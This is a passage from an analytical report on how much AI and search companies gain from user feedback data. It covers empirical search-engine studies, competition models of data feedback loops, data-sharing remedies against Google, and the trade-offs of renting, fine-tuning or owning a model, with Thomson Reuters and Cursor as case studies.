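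Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, used this rule to play down the advantage of having more data, in an interview quoted in The Noisy Channel's *Google's Chief Economist Hal Varian Talks Stats 101* (2009). The argument suited Google's interests as the largest search engine, but the arithmetic is correct. However, the rule covers only random error, and more data does not reduce the bias in who leaves ratings.

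Returns fall even faster when the data is used only to choose between options. Suppose 60 percent of people who search for a phrase want one web page, 40 percent want another, and the search engine ranks the page with more clicks first.

| Clicks so far | Chance that the less popular page is on top |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

The wrong order lowers the share of searchers who find their page on top by 20 percentage points, but after 101 clicks it occurs only 2 percent of the time. More clicks could therefore raise the overall share by at most 0.4 percentage points.

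### Why rare requests matter

Some kinds of request are so rare that a company has hardly any examples of them. Suppose a service receives a million kinds of request. The second most common kind arrives half as often as the most common, the third most common arrives a third as often, and so on. Suppose also that the model handles a kind well once it has seen 100 examples of it, and that further examples add nothing.

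| Requests logged | Kinds learned | Share of traffic handled well |
|---|---|---|
| 144,000 | 100 | 36% |
| 1.4 million | 1,000 | 52% |
| 14 million | 10,000 | 68% |
| 144 million | 100,000 | 84% |
| 1.4 billion | 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in data adds 16 points, or about 5 points per doubling. A curve like this, where every doubling adds the same amount, is called logarithmic. The model keeps improving long after it has learned the common requests because each tenfold increase adds ten times as many kinds of request as the one before, each about a tenth as common.

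### Evidence from search engines

The best measurements come from web search. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) uses logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It takes 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered in the previous year and follows each one for a year as searches accumulate. Comparing common terms with rare ones would have been misleading, because common terms such as "facebook.com" are also easy to answer. The paper measures quality by the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result.

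Clicks can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. People may click less on a news story when it is no longer new, for example. The team therefore counted only the changes in clicks that they could attribute to Bing's choice of top result. They assumed that more data affects clicks only through which results Bing shows and in what order. They then fitted this curve:

click rate = α + β × (*n*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

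Here *n* is the number of past searches for the term, α sets the starting level and β sets the size of the gains. If θ is 0, every search adds the same amount, and as θ approaches 1 the curve becomes logarithmic. The estimate of θ was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.03. On the fitted curve, going from 100 to 200 searches adds about 0.5 percentage points to the click rate, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 0.6 but takes ten times as many additional searches.

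The curve predicts that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate on the top result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Allcott and colleagues warn that this part of their paper rests on strong assumptions and is more speculative than the rest. Data might affect new search terms differently from old ones, and few new terms become popular enough to test the upper end of the curve. The main estimate also leaves out what Bing learns about one term from searches for another, although a version that included this gave similar results.

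*Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, had found gains of a similar size on two large search engines. As new search terms collected their first 1,000 clicks, their click rate rose by about 2 percentage points. Common terms had click rates roughly 20 points higher than rare ones, but the researchers attribute most of that gap to common terms being easier. They point out that a gain of 2 or 3 points may matter more than it seems. If a newcomer could reach a click rate of 60 percent without user data and the established search engines are at about 70, that gain is 20 to 30 percent of the difference.

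*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of its click data, from 0.1 to 100 percent, without changing its algorithm. Using the same queries each time avoided the problem of comparing easy and hard terms. People who did not know where the results came from rated a sample of them, along with results from Google and Bing.

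Cliqz's results for popular queries were about as good as Google's, and using more than about 20 percent of its data did not noticeably improve them. Its results for rare queries were much worse than Google's but were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Rare queries, each entered about once a week on average, made up 74 percent of the traffic. The experiment probably understates the value of data, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts and the researchers reduced all click counts proportionally instead of discarding clicks at random. But it cannot show whether more data would have made Cliqz's results for rare queries as good as Google's, because Google's algorithm may also handle those queries better.

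A company can build up some of this missing data quickly. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese technology company that supplemented its own search suggestions with those of a leading search engine. In a 16-week experiment with more than 2 million users, the company removed the outside suggestions for a randomly chosen group. That group's clicks on suggestions were 8 to 9 percent lower in the first three weeks, but about 4 percent lower by the end. The loss was smaller for queries on which the company had more data of its own, which suggests its own data was replacing the outside help.

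### How the search results fit together

Bing started with a much larger log than Cliqz, which helps explain why Bing's predicted gain looks small beside Cliqz's problems with rare queries. Whether a query is rare also depends on the size of the log, since a query that Cliqz saw once a week would have reached Google far more often. Even at Bing, 38.7 percent of searches were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year.

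The levelling-off at Cliqz is harder to reconcile with Bing's curve, which never flattens. Going from 20 to 100 percent of the data is 2.3 doublings, which on Bing's curve would add a little over 1 percentage point to the click rate. Ratings on a seven-point scale might not show such a small improvement. However, the overlap between Cliqz's and Google's top five results also levelled off at about 20 percent of the data, so the extra data may have added almost nothing for popular queries.

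Returns can rise under some conditions. *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (Schaefer and Sapi, 2023) analysed searches on Yahoo and found that the search engine learned more efficiently from each additional search when it had more information about the people searching. A click from someone with a long history can show what similar users want, while an anonymous click is informative only about users in general. An earlier version of the abstract reported evidence consistent with "locally increasing returns to scale". The published version drops that phrase and concludes only that ignoring the effect might understate the advantage of having more data.

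Returns could rise over a limited range if users build up longer histories as a search engine grows. Suppose each doubling of searches adds 0.3 points when histories are short and 0.5 when they are long, for total gains of 3 and 5 points after ten doublings. As histories lengthen, the search engine moves from the lower curve to the higher one, so each doubling can add more than the last for a while. Once longer histories stop helping, each doubling adds a fixed amount again.

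Schaefer (2025), in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?*, makes the distinction more precise. More users usually bring diminishing returns, but more facts about each user can bring increasing ones. If the correlations between facts vary randomly around zero, the average error in predicting another fact about the user is

error with *k* facts = 1 − *k* × *v* × average of (1/error with *k* − 1 facts)

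where *v* is the variance of the correlations and the error with no facts is 1. As the error falls, the last factor grows, so each new fact helps more. With *v* = 0.001, the first 100 facts reduce the error from 1 to about 0.89, and the next 100 reduce it to about 0.72. The formula assumes that the company already has enough users to know all the correlations exactly. If the facts partly repeat one another, returns usually fall at first and rise later. In a test on real film ratings, a recommendation program gained more and more from each additional film, up to the 2,000 films in the data.

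These results apply most directly to products that learn about individual users. They give less reason to expect increasing returns from correcting a model's general mistakes, because additional users mainly provide more examples of the same problems.

Better algorithms can also change how much data is worth. In the theoretical model in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction* (Colla Rizzi, 2025), data and better analysis reinforce each other while both are scarce, but can replace each other once either is plentiful. *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (Varian, 2019) notes that the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition competition fell for several years although the number of training images stayed the same.

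### What a logarithmic curve means for a feedback loop

If quality rises logarithmically with feedback, a company with a constant number of users gains less each month. Suppose quality rises by 1 point each time the total feedback collected doubles, and old feedback keeps its value. The table shows how much quality rises in a given month if use stays constant, grows each month by the amount of use in the first month, or grows by 10 percent a month.

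| Month | Constant use | Use grows by a fixed amount | Use grows by 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 48 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Monthly gains become steady only if use grows by a constant percentage, and here they settle at about 0.14 points a month. To keep this up, the company needs 88 times as much use in month 48 as in the first month. For gains to increase from month to month, use would have to grow by a rising percentage, which no company can sustain for long. On this curve, gains from feedback therefore accumulate, but there is no lasting technical compounding unless something else, such as a better training method, raises the value of each doubling.

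If feedback also loses value with age, the model's quality levels off once usage stops growing, because new feedback then only replaces outdated feedback.

### What carries over to language models

Language models also show diminishing returns to data, though the curve can have a different shape. Valavi and colleagues found that a small model's error in predicting the next word followed a power law. In its simplest form, the avoidable error is proportional to *n*^(−*b*), where *n* is the amount of data, so each doubling of the data removes a fixed share of the remaining avoidable error. With *b* = 0.5, as in Varian's rule, each doubling removes 29 percent, and quadrupling the data halves the error. With *b* = 0.1, each doubling removes only 7 percent, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. Schaefer notes that in machine learning, returns generally diminish more slowly than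 statistical theory predicts. But a curve for predicting ordinary text does not show how much a model gains from users' complaints or ratings.

A language model can apply a correction to requests it has never seen. If users complain that its emails to suppliers are too long, its emails to landlords may improve too. Search engines also do this, but to a lesser extent. When He and colleagues grouped search terms by the pages people clicked, 1.1 billion rare terms represented only about a tenth as many intentions. Sharing lessons across requests makes rare ones easier to handle, but it also means that a model can learn a general habit, such as writing shorter emails, from relatively little feedback. After that, feedback is most valuable for problems whose fixes do not carry over, such as an unusual error in one software library, and each of these needs its own examples.

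A strong base model also has less to learn from feedback, as the 2019 chatbot experiments by Hancock and colleagues showed. Feedback can still add a lot where the base model and its training data have missed something, as happened when real merchants first used Shopify's workflow agent.

Those chatbot experiments also provide one of the few curves for conversational feedback. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 pieces of feedback added 1.7 points, and going from 40,000 to 60,000 added 1.1. That is close to a logarithmic curve, on which a first gain of 1.7 would be followed by a gain of 1.0. Other flattening curves would fit too, because there were so few measurements and results varied so much between training runs. The bot also chose from a list of ready-made replies instead of writing its own, so its curve may not apply to current models.

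There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026. Cursor, Meta and Shopify report gains for particular releases or periods, but not how those gains depend on the amount of feedback, so it is impossible to tell from their results whether twice as many users would have doubled a gain or barely changed it.

More use can also shorten training cycles, a benefit that these curves omit. If training needs a batch of a fixed size to overcome noise, a company with four times as many users can collect it in a quarter of the time. It can then train on fresher data, even if a larger batch would add little. This benefit is limited too, because training, testing and releasing a checkpoint take time however quickly the feedback arrives.

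A model owner could measure its own curve with a version of the Cliqz experiment. It would train copies of the same checkpoint on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of a month's feedback, tune the training settings for each amount, and test the copies on the same new requests. The owner should report results for common and rare requests separately, since an average could hide continuing gains on rare ones. It should also repeat the training several times, because the difference between half the data and all of it may be smaller than the variation between runs.

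## When more use widens a lead over competitors

Returns to feedback usually diminish, but a company can still pull away from its rivals if their progress slows sooner or never starts. Its lead keeps growing only as long as better answers attract more use, that use produces informative feedback, the feedback improves the model, and competitors can't match the improvement by other means.

Companies have published very little about whether better answers attract more use. Version 14 of Meta's chat characters raised breadth of engagement by 8.8 percent, which allows a rough calculation. If use stays at that level, Meta eventually has about 8.8 percent more feedback, or an eighth of a doubling. Even if a full doubling of feedback would improve the model by as much as version 14 did, which is a generous assumption, the extra feedback would raise use by only another 1.1 percent. The feedback from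 that would add 0.1 percent, bringing the total to about 10 percent, so the loop adds little to the original gain. On a logarithmic curve, a lead grows without limit only if each doubling of feedback improves the model enough to more than double its use relative to competitors.

The calculation leaves out people who switch from a competitor, because Meta's A/B tests compared only its own users. A company could measure switching by releasing a new version in randomly chosen cities first and comparing how many people join or leave.

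### A price war over data

Hagiu and Wright model two companies, an incumbent and an entrant, that compete on price in every period. A product's worth to a customer is its standalone value, which doesn't depend on data, plus a learned value that rises with the number of past customers until it reaches a ceiling. The learned value comes from across-user learning, in which data from some customers improves the product for others. All customers are alike, so one company wins them all in each period. Either company can price below cost in one period to gain data that will improve its product later.

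The entrant wins if its standalone value exceeds the incumbent's by at least

Δ = incumbent's average learned value − entrant's average learned value

Each average covers all future periods and assumes that the company in question wins every one of them. The period *j* steps ahead has a weight of (1 − δ)δ^*j*, where δ is what a dollar in the next period is worth today. Suppose the incumbent has reached its ceiling of 10 points and the entrant has no data:

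| Entrant's learning | δ | Standalone advantage the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a period, up to 10 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 point a period, up to 10 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 points a period, up to 10 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 2 points a period, up to 16 | 0.9 | None |

In the first row, the entrant starts 10 points behind on learned value but needs a standalone advantage of only 2.6 to win, because it is willing to lose money while it catches up. The incumbent is safer if learning is slow or the entrant's investors are impatient. In the last row, the entrant wins even with a slightly worse standalone product because it can eventually learn more from its data.

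In the model, whichever company wins the first period wins all the later ones by a growing margin. The lead therefore compounds, but the company that starts with more data does not always gain it. Who wins depends a lot on prices. If both products had to be free, neither company could subsidise its customers, who would compare only the current products, so the entrant would need the full 10-point advantage. This may help established chatbots with free versions, though a rich entrant could still give away a model that is more expensive to run.

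The value of a head start also depends on the shape of the learning curve. Hagiu and Wright consider an S-shaped curve, on which early data is nearly useless, later data helps a lot, and learning then stops. While both companies are on the flat early part, an advance that brings them closer to the steep part strengthens the incumbent, because its head start becomes useful sooner. Once both are on the steep part, an advance that brings them closer to the point where learning stops weakens the incumbent, because its head start lasts for less time. A better general model probably weakens assistants that already have many users in this way, since it gives every company some of what the incumbent had to learn from feedback.

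### Learning about one customer

An assistant can also learn that a particular customer likes short emails or always books aisle seats. This within-user learning improves the product only for that customer. The same formula determines who wins, but the learned value now depends on how often that customer has used each product.

In the example, an incumbent that knows a customer's habits completely keeps that customer unless the entrant's product is 2.6 points better. A new customer has no history with either company, so if both learn equally fast, the one with the better standalone product wins that customer. The incumbent's knowledge of its other customers doesn't help. Within-user learning therefore helps a company keep customers but does much less to help it win new ones.

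Within-user learning is also less profitable than across-user learning, because customers who expect to become attached to a product demand a lower price before they commit to it. When the losing company would still subsidise customers to win them, across-user learning earns the winner 1/(1 − δ) times as much as within-user learning, or ten times as much if δ is 0.9.

Much of what people tell a chatbot may be this less valuable kind, since the messages Li and colleagues analysed contained far more optional preferences than general requirements.

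### When customers follow each other

The two kinds of learning are more powerful together. People who expect to become attached to a product want the one they think will improve most, which is the one they expect others to choose. If everyone expects the incumbent to win, that expectation alone can make it win, even if neither company has any data yet and both products are free.

Hagiu and Wright calculate that, to overcome this belief, the entrant's product must be better by δ times either the full value of across-user learning or the average value of within-user learning, whichever is smaller. If these values are 4 and 3 points and δ is 0.9, the entrant needs an advantage of 2.7 points. If either kind of learning is worth nothing, the entrant needs no advantage. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits in this way, although anyone can switch to Bing for free.

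The model assumes that customers know how fast each company learns and that one company serves the whole market. Real customers have different tastes, and several AI assistants coexist. The theory gives conditions under which a lead would last, but no evidence that any AI company meets them.

### When a small lead grows

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, let several AI companies share the market. Customers tend to choose more capable models, but not all of them choose the best one. Each company's stock of useful data, *D*, changes at the rate

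η*Q* − μ*D*

where *Q* is the amount of use, η is the amount of useful data that each unit of use yields, and μ is the rate at which data loses value. More data makes the model more capable, which attracts more use.

To find out whether a small lead grows, Zhang and Zhang follow two quantities. Let *x* be a company's lead in capability over the average company, and *z* its lead in data, both in percent. For small leads,

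rate of change of *x* = −*ax* + *bz*

rate of change of *z* = *cx* − μ*z*

*a* measures how quickly a capability lead fades by itself, *b* how strongly a data lead raises capability, and *c* how strongly a capability lead brings in data. If *x* stayed constant, *z* would settle at *cx*/μ. That data lead would raise *x* at a rate of *bcx*/μ, while *x* fades at a rate of *ax*. The capability lead therefore grows if *bc* > *a*μ and shrinks if *bc* < *a*μ.

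When *a* = μ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4, *a*μ is 0.25. If *b* = 0.3, *bc* is 0.12 and the lead disappears over time. If *b* = 0.9, *bc* is 0.36 and the lead grows. The table shows both cases for a company that starts with a lead in capability but none in data.

| Time | Lead with *b* = 0.3 | Lead with *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of the original | 100% of the original |
| 1 | 64% | 72% |
| 5 | 24% | 83% |
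| 10 | 11% | 136% |
| 20 | 2% | 369% |

Both leads shrink at first because the company needs time to collect extra data. At time 1, both are still shrinking, so an observer could easily miss that one is about to grow.

### Does the data ratio decide the outcome?

Zhang and Zhang go further and claim that the outcome depends on η/μ, the ratio of data extraction to data depreciation. In their simulations, four companies coexist if the ratio is below about 1.5, and one takes over the market if it is higher. Their formula for a takeover is

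(η*Q*/μ*D*) × θ(1 − 1/*N*) × γ(1 − α) > *a*

where *N* is the number of companies, θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, and γ(1 − α) measures how strongly capability responds to data.

The formula does not support the claim. It applies at a steady state, where the stock of data is constant, so η*Q* equals μ*D* and the first factor is always 1. If companies extracted twice as much data from each use, they would end up with twice the stock, and the factor would still be 1. The ratio η/μ therefore drops out of the condition. The condition *bc* > *a*μ still contains μ, but it cancels because *c* is proportional to μ. This is because new data replaces old data faster when data ages faster, so a change in use changes the stock sooner.

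With the paper's own values, the remaining factors are 2.5 × 0.75 × 1.3 × 0.65, or about 1.58, well above the 0.6 on the other side. The formula therefore predicts a takeover at any ratio, including the paper's standard case of 1.2, which Zhang and Zhang describe as stable. Their simulations do not entirely fit the supposed threshold either. In 500 runs with ratios within 20 percent of 1.2, all below that threshold, the market still typically ended up more concentrated than it would be with four equal companies.

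The ratio could matter indirectly by changing *b*. But the paper assumes that data and computing power are complements, so if computing power stays the same, each addition of data is less useful than the last. A higher ratio would then weaken the loop, the opposite of what Zhang and Zhang claim.

The paper also assumes the key numbers instead of estimating them from data on competing companies, and it sets η/μ at 1.2 expressly to keep it below the threshold. It therefore can't show that AI is heading for a monopoly, but the condition *bc* > *a*μ is still useful because it identifies what someone would have to measure. The condition also treats *b* as constant. If returns to data diminish, *b* falls as data accumulates, and a lead that grows at first may later stop growing.

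### Better general models and falling prices

Anything that helps rivals catch up raises *a*, the rate at which a lead fades. A new general model can do this suddenly, as seems to have happened to BloombergGPT. But the leader can usually adopt the new model too. If the model adds the same value to both companies' products, the gap stays the same. The leader can also train the new model on its old feedback, as Meta does when it rebuilds its chat models from Llama, so it loses only the part of its advantage that the new model already provides.

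General models may soon match what a company's model gains from user feedback. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that a company whose model stays at a fixed level of capability would struggle to keep a market advantage. To widen a lead, a feedback loop has to keep adding something that general models have not yet learned.

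Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked how quickly the cost of such abilities falls, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66 percent a quarter, and slows to 32 percent two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, a company whose feedback loop gives it a new ability may have only months to profit from it, unless general models are slow to learn that ability.

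Benchmark prices may exaggerate the pressure from cheaper rivals. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used the posted prices of more than 3,000 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more tokens for each task. Zhu's estimate is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changes it by two-thirds. Still, customers ultimately pay for completed work, and a rival that charges less per token may not be cheaper per task.

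### Copying the result of the loop

A competitor can also collect the leader's answers and train its own model on them. Zhang and Zhang mention this practice, called distillation, as one way a model's value leaks out. The competitor needs no users of its own, because the leader's answers already reflect what the leader's model learned from its users. Distillation can transfer a lot, as it did when Liu and colleagues trained Mistral on a stronger model's answers.

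Copying can stop a lead from growing even if the copier never catches up. If the leader improves by 1 point a month and a rival copies it with a three-month delay, the gap stays at 3 points. The gap widens only if the leader's monthly gains grow. If quality rises logarithmically with accumulated feedback, those gains shrink and the gap narrows, unless use keeps growing.

However, a competitor that copies the leader's answers doesn't get the user requests, complaints and corrections that shaped them. It can copy how the leader's model handles an unusual tax form only if it thinks to ask about that form. Copying therefore works better for common requests and general behavior than for rare problems that people discover only by using the product.

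### Orders to share data

Courts and regulators can also make a company share what it has learned from its users. Zhang and Zhang recommend this remedy, and the United States and the European Union have both ordered Google to share search data.

In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. His September 2025 order requires Google to give "qualified competitors" certain search index and user interaction data, but no advertising data (Fortune, 2025). The remedies last six years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute explains that Mehta treated the scale Google had gained through illegal conduct as a "fruit" of that conduct, which the remedy should take away.

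The American remedy is still in dispute. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that he refused in May because sharing was still months away, but left Google free to ask again. Google also says the government's proposals go beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. In October, Google asked the appeals court to overturn the monopoly verdict itself, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have asked for a hearing as early as December 9.

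The European order, adopted in July 2026, also covers AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Rivals are to receive daily records for five years at cost-based prices (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Sharing is due to start in January 2027, but Google, citing privacy, has asked an EU court to suspend the order (The News International, 2026, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*).

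How the data is anonymised could determine whether it is useful. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that stands to receive the data, complained in 2025 that an earlier Google dataset left out more than 99 percent of distinct queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). Removing rare queries protects people's privacy, but smaller search engines need the most help with those queries.

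Hagiu and Wright also warn that an entrant that expects to receive the leader's data soon has less reason to attract customers with low prices now, so the leader can charge more until sharing begins. Customers still benefit overall from sharing if the entrant is so far behind that it would not have subsidized prices much. That seems likely in European search, where Google's share has exceeded 90 percent for years.

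### Reasons a lead might last

Google is the best-known case of a lasting lead. Rijo reports evidence from the American trial that people searched for 3.7 million distinct phrases on Google or Bing over seven days, and that 93 percent of them appeared only on Google. Google collects as much data in 13 months as Bing does in 17.5 years. A smaller competitor can't replace this data by buying a better algorithm, because it never receives most of the rare searches.

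But having much more data does not necessarily make a product much better. Allcott and colleagues predicted that Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly. Google's dominance also had other causes. The court found that Google had maintained its monopoly illegally, and the remedy bans exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine. Google could therefore have kept its users for years even if their data had barely improved its results.

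In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) gives a different reason why AI leaders might stay ahead. He argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem because frontier models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. A company that is both better and cheaper is hard to compete with. But this argument is about technology in general, and a company could have that kind of lead without learning anything from its users.

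The case for a lasting lead from feedback is strongest when competitors can't observe the problem, the leader's answers don't reveal the solution, and general models are slow to learn to solve it. Feedback on a company's internal software or an unusual business process may meet all three conditions. Such a lead could last for years without widening, because the privacy that keeps data from competitors can also prevent the leader from using one customer's data to improve its product for others.

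## What a company gains by owning the model

A company can train a model on user feedback only if it can change the model's weights. Most companies that build AI into a product rent a model, sending each request to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and paying for the tokens. With hosted fine-tuning, a company uploads examples and the provider trains a private version of one of its models. A model owner holds the weights itself, often after downloading an open-weight model.

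| | Renting | Hosted fine-tuning | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can retrain the model | The provider | The customer, for as long as the provider offers the service | The owner, within the licence |
| Who sees the feedback | The customer; the provider also handles the requests and answers | The same, and the provider also receives the training examples | The owner, and any company that runs the model for it |
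| Who can withdraw the model | The provider | The provider | Nobody can recall the files, though the owner could lose the right to use them |
| What the company can take elsewhere | Records, prompts, tests and tools | The same, plus its training examples, but not the trained weights | Everything, including the weights |

Customers of hosted fine-tuning never receive the model they paid to train. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how the customer cleans and uploads its data, the provider trains the model on its own computers, and the customer pays for the training and then for each use.

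The provider can also end the arrangement. In 2025 OpenAI recommended fine-tuning to businesses as the "tailored option", according to Tessl, a software vendor. In May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers, and existing customers cannot start new training after January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models stop working when their base models do, and OpenAI lists January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, eight days later. It lists the date of notice as October 14, 2026, three months before the shutdown, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. Microsoft, which hosts some of the same models, lists March 31, 2027 as the last day for GPT-4o.

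Ordinary companies that rent a model face similar risks. Anthropic can end the contract or raise its published prices with 30 days' notice under its *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI's price changes can take effect 14 days after it posts them, under its business agreement of May 2025. Large customers may negotiate better terms. A company that owns its model still needs chips or a hosting company, but it can move the same model to another host.

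### What a renter can improve

A company that rents its model can run most of a feedback loop. It can record users' reactions, find the failures, make a change, test it and release it. The change is a new instruction, a better example for the model to look up, a repaired tool or a different model. After the complaint about the five-sentence email, the company could add an instruction to keep to the length the user asks for, check it on a few hundred old requests and release it the same day.

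Even companies that sell model training advise customers to try other changes first. *Own Your Intelligence*, a guide by the investment firm Sequoia, cites a rule from Lin Qiao of Fireworks, which sells such training. Under this rule, a company should supply missing facts in the prompt, and consider training if the model behaves wrongly, needs to get better at a specialised task, or is too slow or expensive. Shopify follows a similar order. Its automated agent tries changes to prompts, tools and code before any training, and keeps a change only if the AI judge's score rises.

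C3 AI, which sells software for building business applications, gained a great deal from owning its model. Its programmers use a proprietary system that public training data does not cover. When models could only look up documentation, they passed 11 percent of C3's internal coding tests, according to Lorica. Agents and tools raised the pass rate of frontier models to about 60 percent without changing their weights, but each response took roughly two minutes. C3 then trained its own model, Narwhal, for documentation, customer support and coding with its system.

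C3's experience shows the main limit of this approach, which is that a rented model has to read the same background material and work out the same steps on every request, while a trained model has already learned them. Training can also teach things that are hard to put into words, such as Cursor Tab's estimate of whether a programmer will accept a suggestion.

### How much came from the new weights at Thomson Reuters

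Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news services, launched its own model, Thomson, in August 2026. The company trained an open-weight Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on Thomson Reuters' archives and on examples and judgements from its experts. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues compare Thomson Reuters' model with the original Qwen model and with others that had no such training. The scores are percentages.

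| Test | Qwen3.5 before training | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Legal research with tools | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 91.0 | 82.8 |

Thomson Reuters' training raised the legal average of its model, Thomson, by 5.1 points. But GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, comes within 0.3 points of Thomson without that training. By this measure, switching to a newer base model would have brought nearly the same improvement, although GLM-5.2 may cost more to run. The training improved political neutrality the most, which matters to a company that publishes news.

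The company's most striking result, reported in *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), is that the cited sources supported 83 percent of the claims in Thomson's research reports, compared with 65 and 68 percent for two leading models. However, Thomson searched the company's own legal databases, while the other two searched the open web. The table's row for legal research is a fairer comparison, because every model had the same tools. In that test, training added only 1.6 points, and Claude scored higher than Thomson. The test does not measure exactly the same thing, but it suggests that the databases explain much of the difference in citations. A company that owns such databases could connect them to a rented model.

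Blind tests by experts have the same problem, because only Thomson had the licensed databases. In more than 3,000 rated conversations, experts preferred Thomson to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its advantage was clear on legal questions but smaller on general ones, where it won 43 percent of comparisons against GPT-5.6 Terra and lost 40 percent. Chen and colleagues present this as a test of complete systems and do not credit the result to the model alone.

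Hardly any of this improvement came from customers' behaviour. According to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*, the company does not train on customer data without explicit consent. Its own staff supply much of the feedback. Kardos-Nyheim writes that thousands of the company's experts use Thomson on their hardest problems and can diagnose its failures. Thomson is therefore evidence that a company with a good archive and many experts can improve an open model, but not that customers' use of the model steadily improves it.

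### When the base model changes

Open-weight models improve so quickly that an owner soon has to consider replacing the one it started from. Replacing it discards most of the changes that fine-tuning made to the old weights. Suppose fine-tuning changed one weight from 0.31 to 0.29. The new model has a different number of weights in a different arrangement, so it has no matching weight. Even if two models have the same layout, training them from different starting points can give the weight in the same position a different role.

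When a company replaces its model, it can keep most of what it has besides the weights, including its records of requests, its tests, its training environments and the code that calculates rewards. Complaints about the old model become less useful, because the new model makes different mistakes. The company also has to recheck its AI judge and reward models, since they may misjudge answers in an unfamiliar style. It can still use the old model to write examples for the new one to copy.

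Cursor's switch to Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2 illustrates what a company loses and keeps when it changes base models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that the team tested candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, and whether they could keep track of a program's state. The team also considered their speed in use. Before Cursor trained it, Kimi scored eight points below Composer 1.5 on CursorBench, but training more than made up the difference. The team could reuse the live product's tools and structure in that training. It had also tested part of the method on a small Qwen model, giving three copies different amounts of extra training on code and then identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after the first stage earned higher rewards in the second.

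Kardos-Nyheim says Thomson Reuters has changed base models many times and expects to keep doing so. In March 2026, Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Is Coming, TR’s Own Legally-Trained LLM* (2026) still named models from Meta and Mistral as the kind the company would build on. Chen and colleagues estimate that the whole effort cost about $40 million, most of it for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. The final training run on Qwen took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. Adapting a new base model therefore costs much less than adapting the first one. But going from the first experiments with that Qwen model to a finished product took three months, long enough for better open models to appear. The team expects to be faster next time.

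C3 AI has been through five generations in the same way. Lorica reports that it repeated its process as stronger open models appeared.

Chen and colleagues also suggest building later generations on the company's own checkpoints. That would preserve the changes to the weights, so improvements could accumulate there as well as in the data. But the company would miss the improvements in newer base models. GLM-5.2 averages 77.2 before any legal training. If Thomson Reuters' method added only half as much to GLM-5.2 as to Qwen, GLM-5.2 would average about 80, above the 78.5 of Thomson Reuters' own model. When a much better open model comes out, an owner should therefore test training from that model as well as from its own checkpoint.

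Customers of hosted fine-tuning face the same work but can't choose when to do it. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which is easy to create but hard to keep up to date. When a provider retires a model, renters have to retest their prompts but don't have to repeat any training.

### When owning costs less

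Suppose a company wants its own model for one high-volume task. The figures below are invented.

| Yearly cost before serving the model | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Ten engineers and researchers | 4 |
| Regular training and labelling | 1 |
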